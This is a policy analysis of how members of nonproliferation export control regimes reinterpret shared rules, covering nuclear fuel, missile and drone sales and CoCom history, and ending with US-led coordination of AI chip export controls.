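When a regime has dozens of members, q no longer reflects the judgement of a single rival. Axelrod and Keohane pointed out that a threat of retaliation can fail if members cannot identify the defector, cannot punish it without hitting others, or cannot find anyone willing to take on the burden of punishing it. Supplier regimes have most trouble with the last of these. Lewis's 2011 post on Arms Control Wonk said the reaction to Britain's Saudi missile sale was quiet partly because the injured party was the non-proliferation regime in general, "in other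 words, no one in particular". Lockheed Martin lost a possible sale, but no government lost enough to make an issue of it.

Punishment can also harm the member that carries it out. Other suppliers could have answered China's reactor sales in kind only by abandoning full-scope safeguards themselves, which would have damaged their own security. Keohane's *After Hegemony* distinguishes creating an international regime from maintaining one and stresses that regimes are not easy to create. Members that have one therefore have good reason not to wreck it over a single sale.

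In practice, members have mostly protested and asked questions. Suppose Dornia's response lowers Arland's payoff by only 0.2 a year, instead of 2 as in the game. Then δ must be at least 0.91 even if Dornia is certain to respond, and about 0.98 if the chance is one in four. Weak punishment is a problem with breaches too. Nearly every member considered the first Russian fuel sale to Tarapur a violation, and Russia delivered the fuel anyway. The protests may still have had some effect, as Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, reports that Russia suspended the fuel supply in 2004.

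Unlike the players in the game, many governments are not tempted in the first place, which helps the regimes. If a government loses more from a neighbour's bomb than it gains from a reactor contract, T is smaller than R and it holds back without being threatened. Verdier calls such countries "harmony types". Hibbs describes a Cold War example in which officials in Soviet Ukraine were exporting heavy water, which some reactors use, in quantities just below the 1,000 kg that would have triggered nuclear controls. Moscow could have defended these shipments as compliant with the letter of the rules, but it cracked down on the officials because it did not want more nuclear-armed states on its borders.

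Verdier warns that an informal agreement gives members no reliable way to tell which partners are harmony types. Negotiating and ratifying a treaty takes time and political effort, so a government's willingness to do it reveals something about its intentions. Joining an informal group reveals much less. The nuclear group admitted China in 2004 largely because China promised to follow the guidelines.

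### Do reinterpretations spread?

Critics of these sales often argue that one member's reading encourages the next. In their account, Tarapur led to the exemption for India, which led to more Chinese reactors in Pakistan, and the Black Shaheen led to the Storm Shadow sale to Saudi Arabia. The order of events does not establish this. Showing influence would require evidence that a later seller cited the earlier sale, or that the earlier sale changed the seller's plans or reduced the resistance it met.

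The link between Tarapur and the exemption is weak. Hibbs found little opposition when Russia used the safety exception a second time, in 2006. Opposition had fallen since 2001 because Washington was by then seeking an exemption for India, mainly to build a partnership against a rising China, though it had not adopted Russia's reading. In this case the American change of policy made the Russian reading easier to use, whereas the usual account has the influence running the other way.

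Some of the participants Hibbs consulted trace the precedents back to the 1980s, when France took over as Tarapur's fuel supplier with American agreement. That case has limited relevance, because the group did not make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply until 1992.

The exemption influenced China's sales, but probably affected their timing and reception more than the decision to make them. According to Hibbs, Pakistani officials said in 2006, two years before the exemption, that China already intended to sell more reactors but would not announce the sales until the American agreement with India had won approval. China evidently expected the exemption to help.

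Hibbs also suggests why China let the exemption pass when it could have blocked it. Beijing may have thought that an exemption for India would show that the full-scope condition could be relaxed, and would mute objections to China's own sales. This is informed conjecture about motives. Hibbs's 2011 article called the American deal "a game changer" for China and Pakistan. But because the exemption was a consensus decision, they learned from it that a powerful country could get the rule set aside for a friend. A properly adopted amendment can therefore encourage reinterpretation too.

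China also had reasons unrelated to precedent. Its state nuclear company wanted to build a record as an exporter, and Beijing wanted Pakistan's cooperation on ports and on the Belt and Road Initiative, its overseas infrastructure programme. Hibbs describes changes that affected several suppliers at once, including high hopes for reactor sales in the 2000s and declining American influence. Governments under the same pressures may stretch the same rules at about the same time without copying one another.

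The influence is clearer in the missile cases, where the UAE sale served as a baseline for the Saudi one, but the same companies and governments were behind both sales. The United States has likewise built on its own precedents in relaxing its rules on large drones. These cases show that a government that has reinterpreted a rule once finds it easier to go further. They are much weaker evidence that one member's reading persuades another.

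Competition can lead members to loosen their controls even if they are not persuaded by a looser reading of the rules. Pranay Vaddi and Ola Craft, who both served on the National Security Council under Biden, wrote for CSIS that strict American controls had helped push South Korea to seek space-launch technology from Russia, a fellow member of the missile regime. The United States could disagree with Russia's reading of the guidelines and still see that its own refusal had changed little except the supplier. Repeated experiences like this give a strict member a reason to loosen its controls.

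### The case that the rules survived

Russia, China, France, Britain and the United States made or approved the best-documented sales in the nuclear and missile regimes, which number fewer than ten since 1992. All five are recognised nuclear-weapon states with large industries and little to fear from retaliation by smaller members. Most members do not seem to have followed them, though licensing secrecy probably hides other cases. Hibbs also notes that the missile regime's members agreed to generous readings of its rules so that Brazil, Ukraine and South Korea could join without giving up their offensive missiles.

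The strongest evidence is that France helped to relax one rule for India and later applied a stricter one against it. France had pressed for the 2008 exemption and hoped to sell India reactors. Yet at least three years later, according to Hibbs, it refused to sell India equipment for enriching uranium because the group's 2011 amendment required the buyer to be a party to the NPT. India told other suppliers that it would try to reverse that amendment if it became a member, but all 48 governments would have to agree.

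No government has left either regime over these disputes, but members may stay because they value the rules or because the rules no longer stop them from doing what they want. The officials Hibbs interviewed, however, were confident that no member would knowingly approve sensitive nuclear exports to a country trying to build a bomb.

Suppliers outside the regimes have arguably done more damage than members' reinterpretations. The network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan passed enrichment know-how to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Vaddi and Craft point out that Iran and North Korea built their missile and drone industries outside the missile regime and then exported to Russia. None of this depended on a member reinterpreting the guidelines. Outside supply also helps explain the reinterpretations, since American officials justified their drone policies partly by pointing to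 China's sales.

### How to tell erosion from adaptation

A reinterpretation adapts a rule if members start approving exports that pose little danger but keep refusing those the rule was meant to prevent, and erodes it if they come to approve the dangerous exports too. Both begin with a sale that the old reading would have ruled out, so distinguishing them requires looking at what happens afterwards.

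| What to look for | Adaptation | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Exports outside the new reading | The government still refuses them | It begins to approve them too |
| The limit it announced | The limit holds when a large order tests it | Each new policy moves it |
| A rival's use of the same argument | The government accepts it | It objects, but keeps its own reading |
| The shared text | Members write the reading in or rule it out | Text and practice drift apart |
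| Other members' sales | They keep refusing similar buyers | They loosen their own rules to compete |

The dispute over cruise missile range looks most like adaptation, because members wrote a common way of measuring range into the control list. The Saudi sale makes this less clear, because it suggests that Britain did not treat the missile as one it should refuse to export.

China's reactor sales to Pakistan have weakened the full-scope condition for China. Beijing went beyond the list that members remember from 2004 and has announced no new limit. The condition has held up better among other suppliers, none of which appears to have begun selling reactors to Pakistan.

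American drone policy moved from adaptation towards erosion, because the changes of 2025 went beyond the limits Ford had described in 2020. Vaddi and Craft defend Biden's memorandum as a way to adhere to the regime while adjusting licensing policy. They say officials still keep missile technology from adversaries, and that allies who gain access have an incentive to strengthen their own export controls. Their claim would be easier to assess if the government had published the memorandum's criteria. They also suggest that Washington look for more flexibility over drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, which would move the limit again.

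Licensing figures could settle part of the argument, but they are easy to misread. Vaddi and Craft say that companies and foreign buyers came to expect that Category I exports would be refused, and stopped thinking it was worth applying. Suppose a government refuses nine out of ten applications. Afterwards only the two most promising buyers apply, and it refuses one of them. The refusal rate has fallen from 90 to 50 per cent, though officials are applying the same standard. An analyst would need to know about informal enquiries and abandoned deals as well as formal decisions, and governments publish little about any of these.

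The number of countries with nuclear weapons is even less informative. Vaddi and Craft observe that it was nine when the missile regime began and is nine today, but in between South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea built some. Supplier regimes were only one influence on either outcome.

The most practical test of a rereading is how the government that made it reacts when a rival uses the same argument. If Washington believes that reviewing large drones like fighter aircraft is a sound reading of the missile guidelines, it should accept the same reading from Russia, even for sales to buyers Washington distrusts. If it would protest, it is claiming an exception for itself and its friends.

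## Which features of regime design have resisted reinterpretation?

Once a government has announced an interpretation of a rule that suits it, the other members can do little except protest, tolerate it or copy it. They have more influence earlier, when they write the rules. The nuclear, missile and chemical regimes have each tried to leave less room for reinterpretation, as CoCom did before them. The most useful evidence comes from cases where a government had a reason to stretch a rule, whether or not it did.

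### Bans and presumptions

MTCR members may approve the sale of a Category I missile in rare cases, so a government that wants to sell one can argue about the buyer, the purpose and the strength of its reasons. Under the guidelines, however, transfers of the factories that make such missiles "will not be authorised", although only "until further notice". The seller can then argue only about whether the equipment is a production facility, and members narrowed that question in 2009 when they agreed on what the term meant.

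The factory ban has held up in public statements, even from the government that stretched the presumption furthest. In the paper that New Paradigms Forum reprints, Ford argued that governments can overcome any presumption, but he called the factory ban the closest the regime comes to "an actual prohibition" and promised that the United States would keep it.

This evidence is weak because most sellers also have a commercial reason to respect the ban, since a factory can turn a customer into a competitor. Drones will be a harder test. The ban covers only factories for Category I items, so a government that reviews a large drone as a Category II item could claim that its factory belongs in Category II as well. Ford ruled this out in 2020, but General Atomics has since discussed producing MQ-9Bs in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Assembling American parts there might comply with the ban, but Washington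 would have to breach or reinterpret it to approve a plant that could build the complete aircraft.

Spector explains that the UN Security Council used the MTCR's control list to define what no country may send to North Korea or, in effect, to Iran, and left exporting governments no discretion. This goes further than the regime itself, and governments cannot easily reinterpret such a rule. Both countries' missile programmes still grew, partly through secret cooperation that export controls could hardly reach.

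### Agreed measurements

In 2002, MTCR members agreed to calculate range at the most fuel-efficient altitude. After that, no seller could credibly repeat the sea-level calculation that France and Britain had used for the Black Shaheen. But an agreed measurement does not help if a government accepts the result and changes its consequences. Nobody disputes that a Reaper exceeds the Category I threshold, and the American drone policy did not depend on denying it.

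Something similar happened in the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members had agreed to require export licences for computers faster than 28,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). According to GAO's 2002 review of the four regimes, the United States kept this limit but added an exception that let companies sell computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS to countries such as China, India and Russia without a licence. In January 2002 the president announced that the exception would rise to 190,000, nearly seven times the agreed limit. Several members accused the United States of acting alone, and State Department officials worried that other governments would start dropping items from their own lists. That September the members raised the shared limit to 190,000.

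The number did not restrain the United States, but it kept the dispute simple because every member could see how far American practice had moved from the rule. Within eight months, the text and the practice matched again.

Verbal definitions have resisted reinterpretation less well. In 1994, members agreed on a definition of "essential for the safe operation", but Russia later sold fuel to Tarapur anyway. It could still claim to comply because the definition depended on judgements about hazards and realistic alternatives.

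### Exceptions that only the group can grant

In all four current regimes, the government that wants to make a sale also decides whether an exception covers it. In CoCom, by contrast, a government that wanted to sell an embargoed item to a communist country had to request an exception from the other members. Their representatives considered these requests at weekly meetings in Paris and could approve them only unanimously.

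Members made 5,322 requests from 1974 to 1977, and the committee refused 101 of them, or about 2 per cent, according to figures reproduced in the US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). The United States made roughly two-fifths of the requests and had none refused. In 1977, the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed.

Governments often kept awkward cases away from the committee, so the low rate does not show how strict it was. Some decided they did not need to submit a sale. Others settled the matter directly with allied leaders, as happened when Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China. A government could also go ahead after a refusal by declaring a "national interest exception". A State Department official estimated that members had done this about twelve times in thirty years.

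That outlet probably helped the rule last. A government that badly wanted a sale could make it as an admitted exception, without claiming that the embargo did not cover it. The other members would object, but they would not have to argue about what the rule meant.

The veto on exceptions had little support in CoCom's written rules. CoCom's *Record of Discussion on the Revision of the Strategic Export Controls* (1959) describes a meeting that January at which members revised the exceptions procedure. Britain had proposed letting the exporting country decide after hearing the others, while the United States wanted to require unanimity. They compromised by writing only that exceptions would follow "full consideration by the Committee". Britain then put on record that the decision rested "exclusively with the exporting country", and the Danish, Italian and Japanese delegates agreed. The American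 delegate did not deny that right, but he warned that breaches of unanimity could seriously endanger the controls. The German delegate expected "practically no departure from the unwritten rule of unanimity".

Several members had recorded an interpretation of the rules that would have ended the veto, but they hardly relied on that interpretation over the next twenty years. A common adversary, American influence and the habit of meeting every week evidently did more to preserve the veto than the wording of the rules.

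Members still disagreed about what the rules meant despite this procedure. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, which a panel of American experts wrote in the 1980s, found that members frequently read CoCom's requirements differently. They sometimes disagreed about whether a product needed the committee's approval or fell under national discretion. A government that decided a product fell under national discretion did not have to request an exception.

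Today's regimes could hardly copy the CoCom veto, because their members are not all allies. Russia could block American missile exports, and the United States could block Russian reactor sales. The NSG has used group approval for one large exemption, India's in 2008, and the written limits on that exemption have held. When members tightened their rules on enrichment technology in 2011, Indian media accused them of breaking a promise of "full" nuclear cooperation. Hibbs (2011), in *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade*, pointed out that the 2008 decision had kept sensitive exports subject to paragraphs 6 and 7 of the guidelines, and that India had known members meant to revise those paragraphs.

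Members could apply the same idea to old deals by publishing a closed, dated list of exempted contracts, which would settle the extent of the exemption before anyone wanted to enlarge it. No supplier regime appears to have published such a list, so the evidence is indirect. The old agreement for Kudankulam named two reactors, while the one for Chashma named none, and this contrast suggests that specific exemptions are harder to stretch. But Russia also hoped the group would relax its rules for India, which gave it a reason to wait.

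### Refusals, consultation and notice

The no-undercut rule limits a member's freedom without giving any other member a vote. The Australia Group's version is precise: members must consult about any export "essentially identical" to one that another member has refused. The guidelines define this as the same chemical or biological agent, or equipment with the same or similar specifications and performance, going to the same consignee. The duty ends when the refusal expires or the member that issued it withdraws it.

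Under this rule, a member is unlikely to undercut another by accident. A member that wants to undercut another must first hear its reasons for refusing the sale, but can still sell afterwards. A buyer can also get around the definition by ordering through a different company, and the rule does not apply to refusals under catch-all controls.

The group's guidelines also address attempts to follow the wording of the controls while defeating their purpose. Exporters should not avoid the controls by putting a listed component into an unlisted machine if the component is the machine's main element and the buyer could remove it. Members should also not allow the sale of a whole plant designed to make a chemical or biological agent.

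The Australia Group has had no public dispute comparable to those over Tarapur or the Black Shaheen, but GAO's findings make it hard to credit the no-undercut rule. Members of the Australia Group, the MTCR and the NSG report the licences they refuse but not the ones they approve, so nobody can check whether one member has undercut another. A State Department official told GAO that the members were "self-policing". Depending on the regime, between 45 and 65 per cent of members had never reported a refusal, and three countries accounted for 66 per cent of all 951 notifications. Some governments, including those of Australia, France and Japan, informally discouraged applications they expected to refuse, so they had no refusals to report in those cases.

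The United States even adopted a narrow reading of the duty to report. Between 1996 and 2001 it refused 27 licences for items on the Australia Group's lists, for buyers in countries such as China, India and Syria, and reported none of the refusals to the group. Fifteen involved chemicals that could serve as ingredients for toxic agents. The State Department said it did not have to report the refusals because officials had made them for reasons other than preventing chemical and biological weapons, but officials of the group's secretariat thought members should report every refusal of a listed item. The United States gained nothing obvious from its reading, and other members could have unknowingly undercut it by selling the same goods to the same buyers.

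The speed at which members share refusals matters too. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Multilateral instruments and standards for dual use export controls*, a training course, dates the NSG's exchange of refusals to 1992. By 2002 the group circulated them electronically in about two days, whereas the MTCR sent them on paper once a month. The chair of one regime told GAO that a month was more than enough time for a buyer to find another seller. Wassenaar has no formal no-undercut rule. Casey reports that the Senate Banking Committee cited this gap in 2001 when it called Wassenaar "the least effective" of the regimes.

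Prior notice of a sale gives other members a chance to object before delivery. Because the NSG's safety exception calls for notice, members could contest the Tarapur sale two months before the fuel began to arrive, although they did not stop it. The grandfather clause does not call for notice, so other governments had to ask China what it intended to build at Chashma.

A duty to give notice also weakens when the seller decides how to classify the transfer. MTCR members notify each other before Category I transfers, but a seller that classifies a missile outside Category I, as France did, can consider itself exempt. Ford promised that the United States would keep giving notice of Category I transfers after 2020, presumably including the slow drones that it now reviewed under looser rules.

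### Domestic and EU law

When members write the guidelines into domestic law, customs officers and courts can enforce them, and companies that evade them commit a crime. The WTO's profile of the Australia Group lists national controls on every listed item among the criteria for membership. When the Bureau of Industry and Security added new items to American regulations in 2020, it noted that the controls would become multilateral only as individual members implemented them.

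Domestic law restrains exporters better than it restrains the government that writes it. Russia's 1992 decree was stricter than the guidelines until Putin's government amended it, three months before the Tarapur contract. The US Commerce Department wrote the American interpretation of the drone rules into its own regulations in January 2021. Both governments used domestic law to give a new policy legal force.

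Even when members adopt the same rule, their laws can give it different meanings. All Australia Group members agreed in 2002 to adopt catch-all controls. GAO found that in some countries the government must prove that an exporter knew its goods would support a weapons programme, while in others, including the United States, it need only show that the exporter knew or suspected this. Members also adopt changes at different speeds. The EU took three months to adopt the changes that Wassenaar's members agreed in December 2000, and the United States took fifteen months.

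EU law is harder for a single government to change. According to SIPRI, the EU bases its common export control rules on the regimes' lists. A member state cannot delete an item from the common list to help one of its companies. But national authorities still decide on licences, and most of the reinterpretations in the nuclear and missile regimes concerned licensing decisions rather than the content of a list.

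### Penalties from outside

A 1990 American law requires sanctions on foreigners who export items on the MTCR's control list to countries outside the regime. Anthony describes how the United States used it against Chinese companies in 1991 and 1993, then lifted the sanctions in 1994 after China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km. Because of the word "inherently", a seller could not escape the promise by advertising a heavier warhead and a shorter range.

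China's written commitments improved more than its companies' conduct. It made further promises in 1998 and 2000, and in 2002 it published a control list close to the MTCR's. But the United States again imposed sanctions on a Chinese company and a Pakistani one in September 2001, and Spector lists further rounds against Chinese companies in 2003, 2004 and 2017. China complained that Washington was applying American law to conduct that broke no promise China had made.

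These sanctions are least useful against reinterpretation by the regime's own members. Spector notes that members are generally protected from them, and that governments outside the regime can gain exemption by pledging to the United States that they will follow the guidelines, as Israel has done. The prospect of exemption encourages outsiders to accept the guidelines. When the United States changed its own interpretation of the guidelines, no other government could impose a comparable penalty.

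CoCom's early years show how an outside penalty can support a group's procedure. Under the Battle Act of 1951, the United States could end aid to allies that shipped embargoed goods to communist countries. The threat was serious at first because American aid to Western Europe was worth about $6.3 billion in 1949, while trade between Western and Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

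The United States never ended aid under the act. When CoCom approved a sale as an exception, the president could cite the approval to justify continuing aid, so allies had an incentive to bring sales to the committee instead of arguing that the embargo did not cover them. The Office of Technology Assessment could not tell whether the threat of losing aid had deterred sales or whether American leaders had avoided confrontations with allies.

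### Did the 2011 enrichment rules change anything?

Plants that enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel can make material for power reactors or for bombs. From 1978 the NSG guidelines asked suppliers only to "exercise restraint" in exporting this technology. After the Khan network's sales were discovered, President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that members stop selling it to countries that did not already have it. Nearly all the other members objected. The group negotiated export criteria instead, produced a draft in 2008 and adopted a revised version in June 2011, after South Africa dropped its remaining objections.

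Under the 2011 rules, a supplier should sell this technology only if the buyer:

- is a party to the NPT and fully complies with it;
- has full-scope safeguards and complies with them, and the IAEA has not cited it for serious failings;
- reports to the UN on its export controls;
- follows international nuclear safety standards;
- has agreed with the supplier on permanent safeguards and on limits to passing the technology on.

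A buyer is also ineligible if more than one member has recently refused it controlled goods, so denial notifications directly affect later sales.

Other governments can check most of these conditions much more easily than they can check "restraint". The negotiators dropped several vaguer ones after Turkey objected, including whether the buyer had a "credible and coherent rationale" for wanting enrichment. The final text allows suppliers to consider "any relevant factors" at their own discretion. Hibbs concluded that the deletion made no practical difference, because suppliers could still judge a buyer's reasons. This discretion mostly lets suppliers be stricter, since they can refuse a buyer that meets every criterion but have no similar freedom to approve one that fails.

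One condition was ambiguous from the start. Many members wanted buyers to accept the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, but Argentina and Brazil had not signed one. The final text allows sales to a country without a protocol if, "pending" one, the country has suitable safeguards, which can include a regional arrangement like theirs. Brazil takes this to mean that it does not need a protocol. Hibbs reports that members knew the wording was vague and accepted it to get consensus on the rest.

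Suppliers showed restraint long before they had criteria. According to Hibbs, members had willingly transferred this technology in very few cases since 1978, mostly to countries that already had it. The Khan network's technology came from Dutch and German programmes, but Pakistan had stolen it. Suppliers thus stayed cautious for more than thirty years under the loosest wording in the guidelines, while the much more precise full-scope condition was under strain within a decade.

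The suppliers' shared interests explain this better than the wording of the rules. Suppliers did not want to help anyone make bomb material, and those with a profitable fuel business had little reason to create competitors. In the last section, France's refusal to sell India enrichment equipment was the best evidence that the 2011 rules restrained a seller. Hibbs's earlier account weakens that evidence, because French officials had made clear before the negotiations ended that French industry would not transfer such technology to India. The rules may have given France a convenient reason for a decision it had already made.

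The criteria could still matter if a supplier's interests change, or if other countries develop the technology and start to export it. Hibbs expected the new text to help those future suppliers decide what they should do to show restraint.

### The features in the four main cases

In the table, "overridden" means that the government went ahead despite the feature, rewrote it, or treated its sale as outside it.

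| Feature | Tarapur fuel | Chashma 3, 4 and 5 | Black Shaheen | US drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ban on the sale | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent for aircraft; present for factories |
| Agreed measurement or definition | Present, overridden | Absent | Absent until 2002 | Present, overridden |
| Closed list of exempted deals | Absent | Confidential statement only, overridden | Absent | Absent |
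| Approval by the group | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| No-undercut rule | Present, no known effect | Present, no known effect | Not known | Present, no known effect |
| Prior notice | Present, followed | Absent | Overridden by classification | Present, kept on paper |
| Rule in domestic law | Present, overridden | Not known | Present, but ministers decided | Present, overridden |
| Outside penalty | No known use | No known use | US law present, no known use | Absent |

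Tarapur is the most informative case because Russia faced several safeguards at once. Russia gave notice as required, but it overrode the agreed definition and rewrote its own law. The safeguards did not prevent the sale, but they exposed it early and put almost every member's opposition on record. China faced fewer safeguards and met a much more muted response.

In these cases, no government faced a ban on the sale it wanted to make or needed the group's permission. This could be because bans and group approval deter governments from trying to reinterpret the rules, or because members accept strict rules only where few of them want to sell. The factory ban and the enrichment rules both fit the second explanation. CoCom is better evidence for group approval, since its members wanted to trade and still submitted more than a thousand requests a year, but they were also military allies.

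Four cases cannot settle the question, especially as each became known because a sale went ahead. An official who reads a guideline and drops a plan leaves no public record. Researchers who learn of such episodes may be unable to reveal their sources. Brockmann (2019) anonymised references in a study of the regimes because of their confidentiality. GAO withheld the names of every country except the United States from its figures on refusals because the information was classified. SIPRI (2025) also lists calls for more transparency among the challenges for the Australia Group.

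The evidence supports only limited conclusions. A precise rule can close a specific loophole, as the range definition did, but a determined government can look for another. Notice and consultation reveal a new interpretation sooner. Only rules that take the decision away from the seller limit national discretion itself, and states outside a close alliance have rarely accepted such rules.

### When strict wording goes out of date

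The main argument against strict wording is that technology changes faster than members can amend the rules. Ford wrote that time can damage "even the wisest set of standards" if they rest on fixed technical limits, and gave the MTCR's Category I threshold as an example of an outdated limit. He contrasted the MTCR with American work on rules for cyberspace, which defined irresponsible behaviour by its effects rather than by the tools used.

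Strict rules can also lead governments to seek looser readings of other rules. At the 1959 CoCom meeting, the German delegate agreed that the new text should make exceptions very difficult to obtain. He then asked for a more flexible interpretation of a separate procedure for small shipments, so that it would cover borderline cases worth $25,000 to $30,000. The Danish delegate replied that his government feared this would weaken the whole system.

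But a rule about effects or purposes is no safer from reinterpretation. The phrase that Russia stretched in the Tarapur case contained no technical limit that could go out of date. It described a purpose, safe operation, and Russia's reading was possible because that purpose was so broad.

A better remedy would make strict rules easier to update. The National Academies panel thought CoCom should require unanimity to add an item to its list but not to remove one. If a single objection kept an outdated control in place, other members would accept it formally but enforce it laxly. The panel also suggested a "sunset" provision, under which some entries would lapse at the next review unless members agreed to keep them.

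A sunset rule would shift the advantage to governments that want looser controls. Under the present consensus rule, one member can keep an outdated entry on the list, whereas a sunset rule would let one member remove a useful entry by refusing to renew it. CoCom's members could take that risk because they shared an adversary, and the panel suggested limiting the provision to a less important class of items. Russia already blocks new entries in three regimes, and a sunset rule would allow it to remove old ones.

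Fixed numbers do not always lead to reinterpretation, either. Wassenaar's members took eight months to raise their computer limit to the American level in 2002. The MTCR's members discussed the American drone proposal for more than two years without agreeing. Many governments considered each limit outdated, but at least one MTCR member was willing to block the change.

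## How are export controls on AI chips coordinated, and how have governments reread them?

Wassenaar's members agreed on a shared limit for exported computers, but they have no such rule for the chips that companies now use to train AI models. In October 2022, the United States began restricting sales of those chips to China on its own, then persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the machines that make them. The three governments never published what they agreed. The United States has since changed its licensing policy several times, and a Dutch or Japanese official who objects has no shared text to cite.

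### Why a few countries can control the chips

The American companies Nvidia and AMD design the chips at the centre of most disputes. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures them, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory they use. Their factories depend on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns of the most advanced chips.

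Plurilateral controls, meaning matching export controls that a few like-minded states adopt outside a full regime, can therefore cover this trade with far fewer members than the NSG has. But the controls weaken if one of those states stays out. After the October 2022 rules came out, an American official admitted to Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

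The costs also fall unevenly. Rogowsky, a former chief economist of the US International Trade Commission, reports that ASML has earned about 15 per cent of its revenue from China in recent years. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China would not "just swallow this" if the Dutch followed the American controls. Dutch officials have pressed for a common EU policy, partly so that their country does not face retaliation alone.

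### Why Wassenaar could not do the job

Chips and chipmaking machines are dual-use goods, so Wassenaar would be the natural place to agree on controls. But members can usually add items only once a year, the process can take three years even in good conditions, and Russia can veto the result. Under its founding document, the arrangement also "will not be directed against any state or group of states". The American chip rules single out China, so members could not have adopted them in that form even without Russian opposition.

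Russia only partly explains Wassenaar's slowdown. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* found that the group's output dropped sharply after 2018, four years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2018 the US Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which required the Commerce Department to act quickly against risks from emerging technologies, alone if necessary. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that Washington put less effort into the shared list once it had a faster option. Members have still agreed on some changes since the invasion, including those the EU copied into its own list this September.

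Since 2024, some members have also used an approach that officials call "Wassenaar minus one". Like-minded governments agree on an entry that Russia would block, and each then adds it to its national list. Casey distinguishes closed groups with a standing institution, such as CoCom, from ad hoc coordination among a few governments. The chip controls are ad hoc. As far as outsiders can tell, the participants have no equivalent of CoCom's weekly meetings and no procedure for approving exceptions to each other's rules.

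### The American rules and the 2023 understanding

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security banned unlicensed sales of high-end AI chips to anyone operating in China. It also restricted chipmaking equipment and other items for use in advanced Chinese chip factories. US allies had not agreed to these controls beforehand.

In January 2023 the Biden administration reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan to bring their policies closer to the October rules. According to Rogowsky, the three governments settled for a "mutual understanding" of each other's priorities instead of a formal commitment, and they declined to publish the terms. Outsiders have had to infer them from the national rules that followed. The Netherlands announced restrictions in March 2023 and issued a regulation in June that required licences for chipmaking equipment it had not previously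 controlled. Japan announced licence requirements for 23 types of equipment the same year.

The Dutch and Japanese controls only partly match the American ones. They cover chipmaking machines, while the American rules also cover finished chips. The American rules also apply to China as a whole, and CSIS found that no ally had chip controls of that kind, with the partial exception of Taiwan.

Washington used legal pressure as well as persuasion. Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over some goods that foreign companies make abroad using American technology, software or equipment. The bureau asserted this authority over ASML's lithography machines until the Dutch government adopted comparable controls. In December 2024 it extended the rule to some foreign-made equipment containing any American-origin chip, and defined "American-origin" so broadly that almost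 every chip in the world qualifies. This gives other governments a reason to adopt matching controls, because they then at least make the licensing decisions themselves. The Battle Act gave CoCom's members a similar incentive in the 1950s, when Washington could threaten to cut their aid.

### Which powers the allies have

Most US allies built their export control laws around the four supplier regimes, so they can easily control whatever is on the regimes' lists. CSIS found that they can generally add items of their own too, but lack several other powers that the United States has.

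| Power | United States | Netherlands and other EU states | Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control items that no regime lists | Yes | Yes, for public security or human rights | Yes |
| Restrict named foreign companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Yes, but more narrowly |
| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Yes, including use in advanced chip factories | Mainly for weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses |
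| Control services by its own citizens and companies | Yes, including support for advanced chip production in China | No close equivalent | No close equivalent |
| Control goods made abroad with its technology | Yes | No close equivalent | No close equivalent |

China has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020, and its export control system now includes versions of several American powers that the allies lack, such as controls on goods made in other countries.

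The allies' weaker powers over services matter most for machines already in Chinese factories. A lithography machine needs spare parts, software updates and visiting engineers for as long as it runs, so installed machines stay productive if a government stops new sales but allows servicing. In October 2022 the United States told its citizens and companies they needed a licence for any activity supporting advanced chip production in China, even if no controlled goods were involved. That rule does not cover a Dutch engineer working for a Dutch company in the Netherlands.

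Allied governments can use their control lists to restrict some servicing, because Wassenaar's definition of "technology" includes technical assistance. But according to SIPRI, technology controls cover only information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. Teaching a customer to get the finest possible patterns from a listed machine might be covered, while replacing a worn pump probably would not be. Two governments could list the same machine and still disagree about how much help its owner may receive.

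A lack of legal powers is not the main reason the allies' rules fall short of the American ones. The Dutch government, for instance, found enough authority in an EU provision on "public security" that gives terrorism as its example and does not mention chips. CSIS concluded that willingness to act and the capacity to enforce controls also matter.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia responded to the October 2022 rules by selling Chinese customers slightly slower chips that fell below the new limits. The bureau concluded that these provided "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and in October 2023 it widened the limits to catch them, partly by adding a measure of performance density, or computing power relative to chip size. The first limits had the same weakness that France and Britain used to sell the Black Shaheen. A product could stay under the number and still do most of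 what the rule was meant to prevent. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which Washington did not restrict until the October 2023 update. When DeepSeek released the model in January 2025, its performance startled investors.

Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. The table shows what followed and the kind of evidence for each step.

| Date | Change | Evidence |
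|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Washington requires a licence for the H20 | Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator |
| June to August 2025 | Washington agrees to license the H20, in return for 15 per cent of the proceeds | Press reports |
| January 2026 | H200-class chips move from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review | Published regulation |
| November 2026 | New licences for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies | Published regulation |
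| November 2026 | Nvidia stops shipping the H200 line to China | Nvidia's statement to investors |

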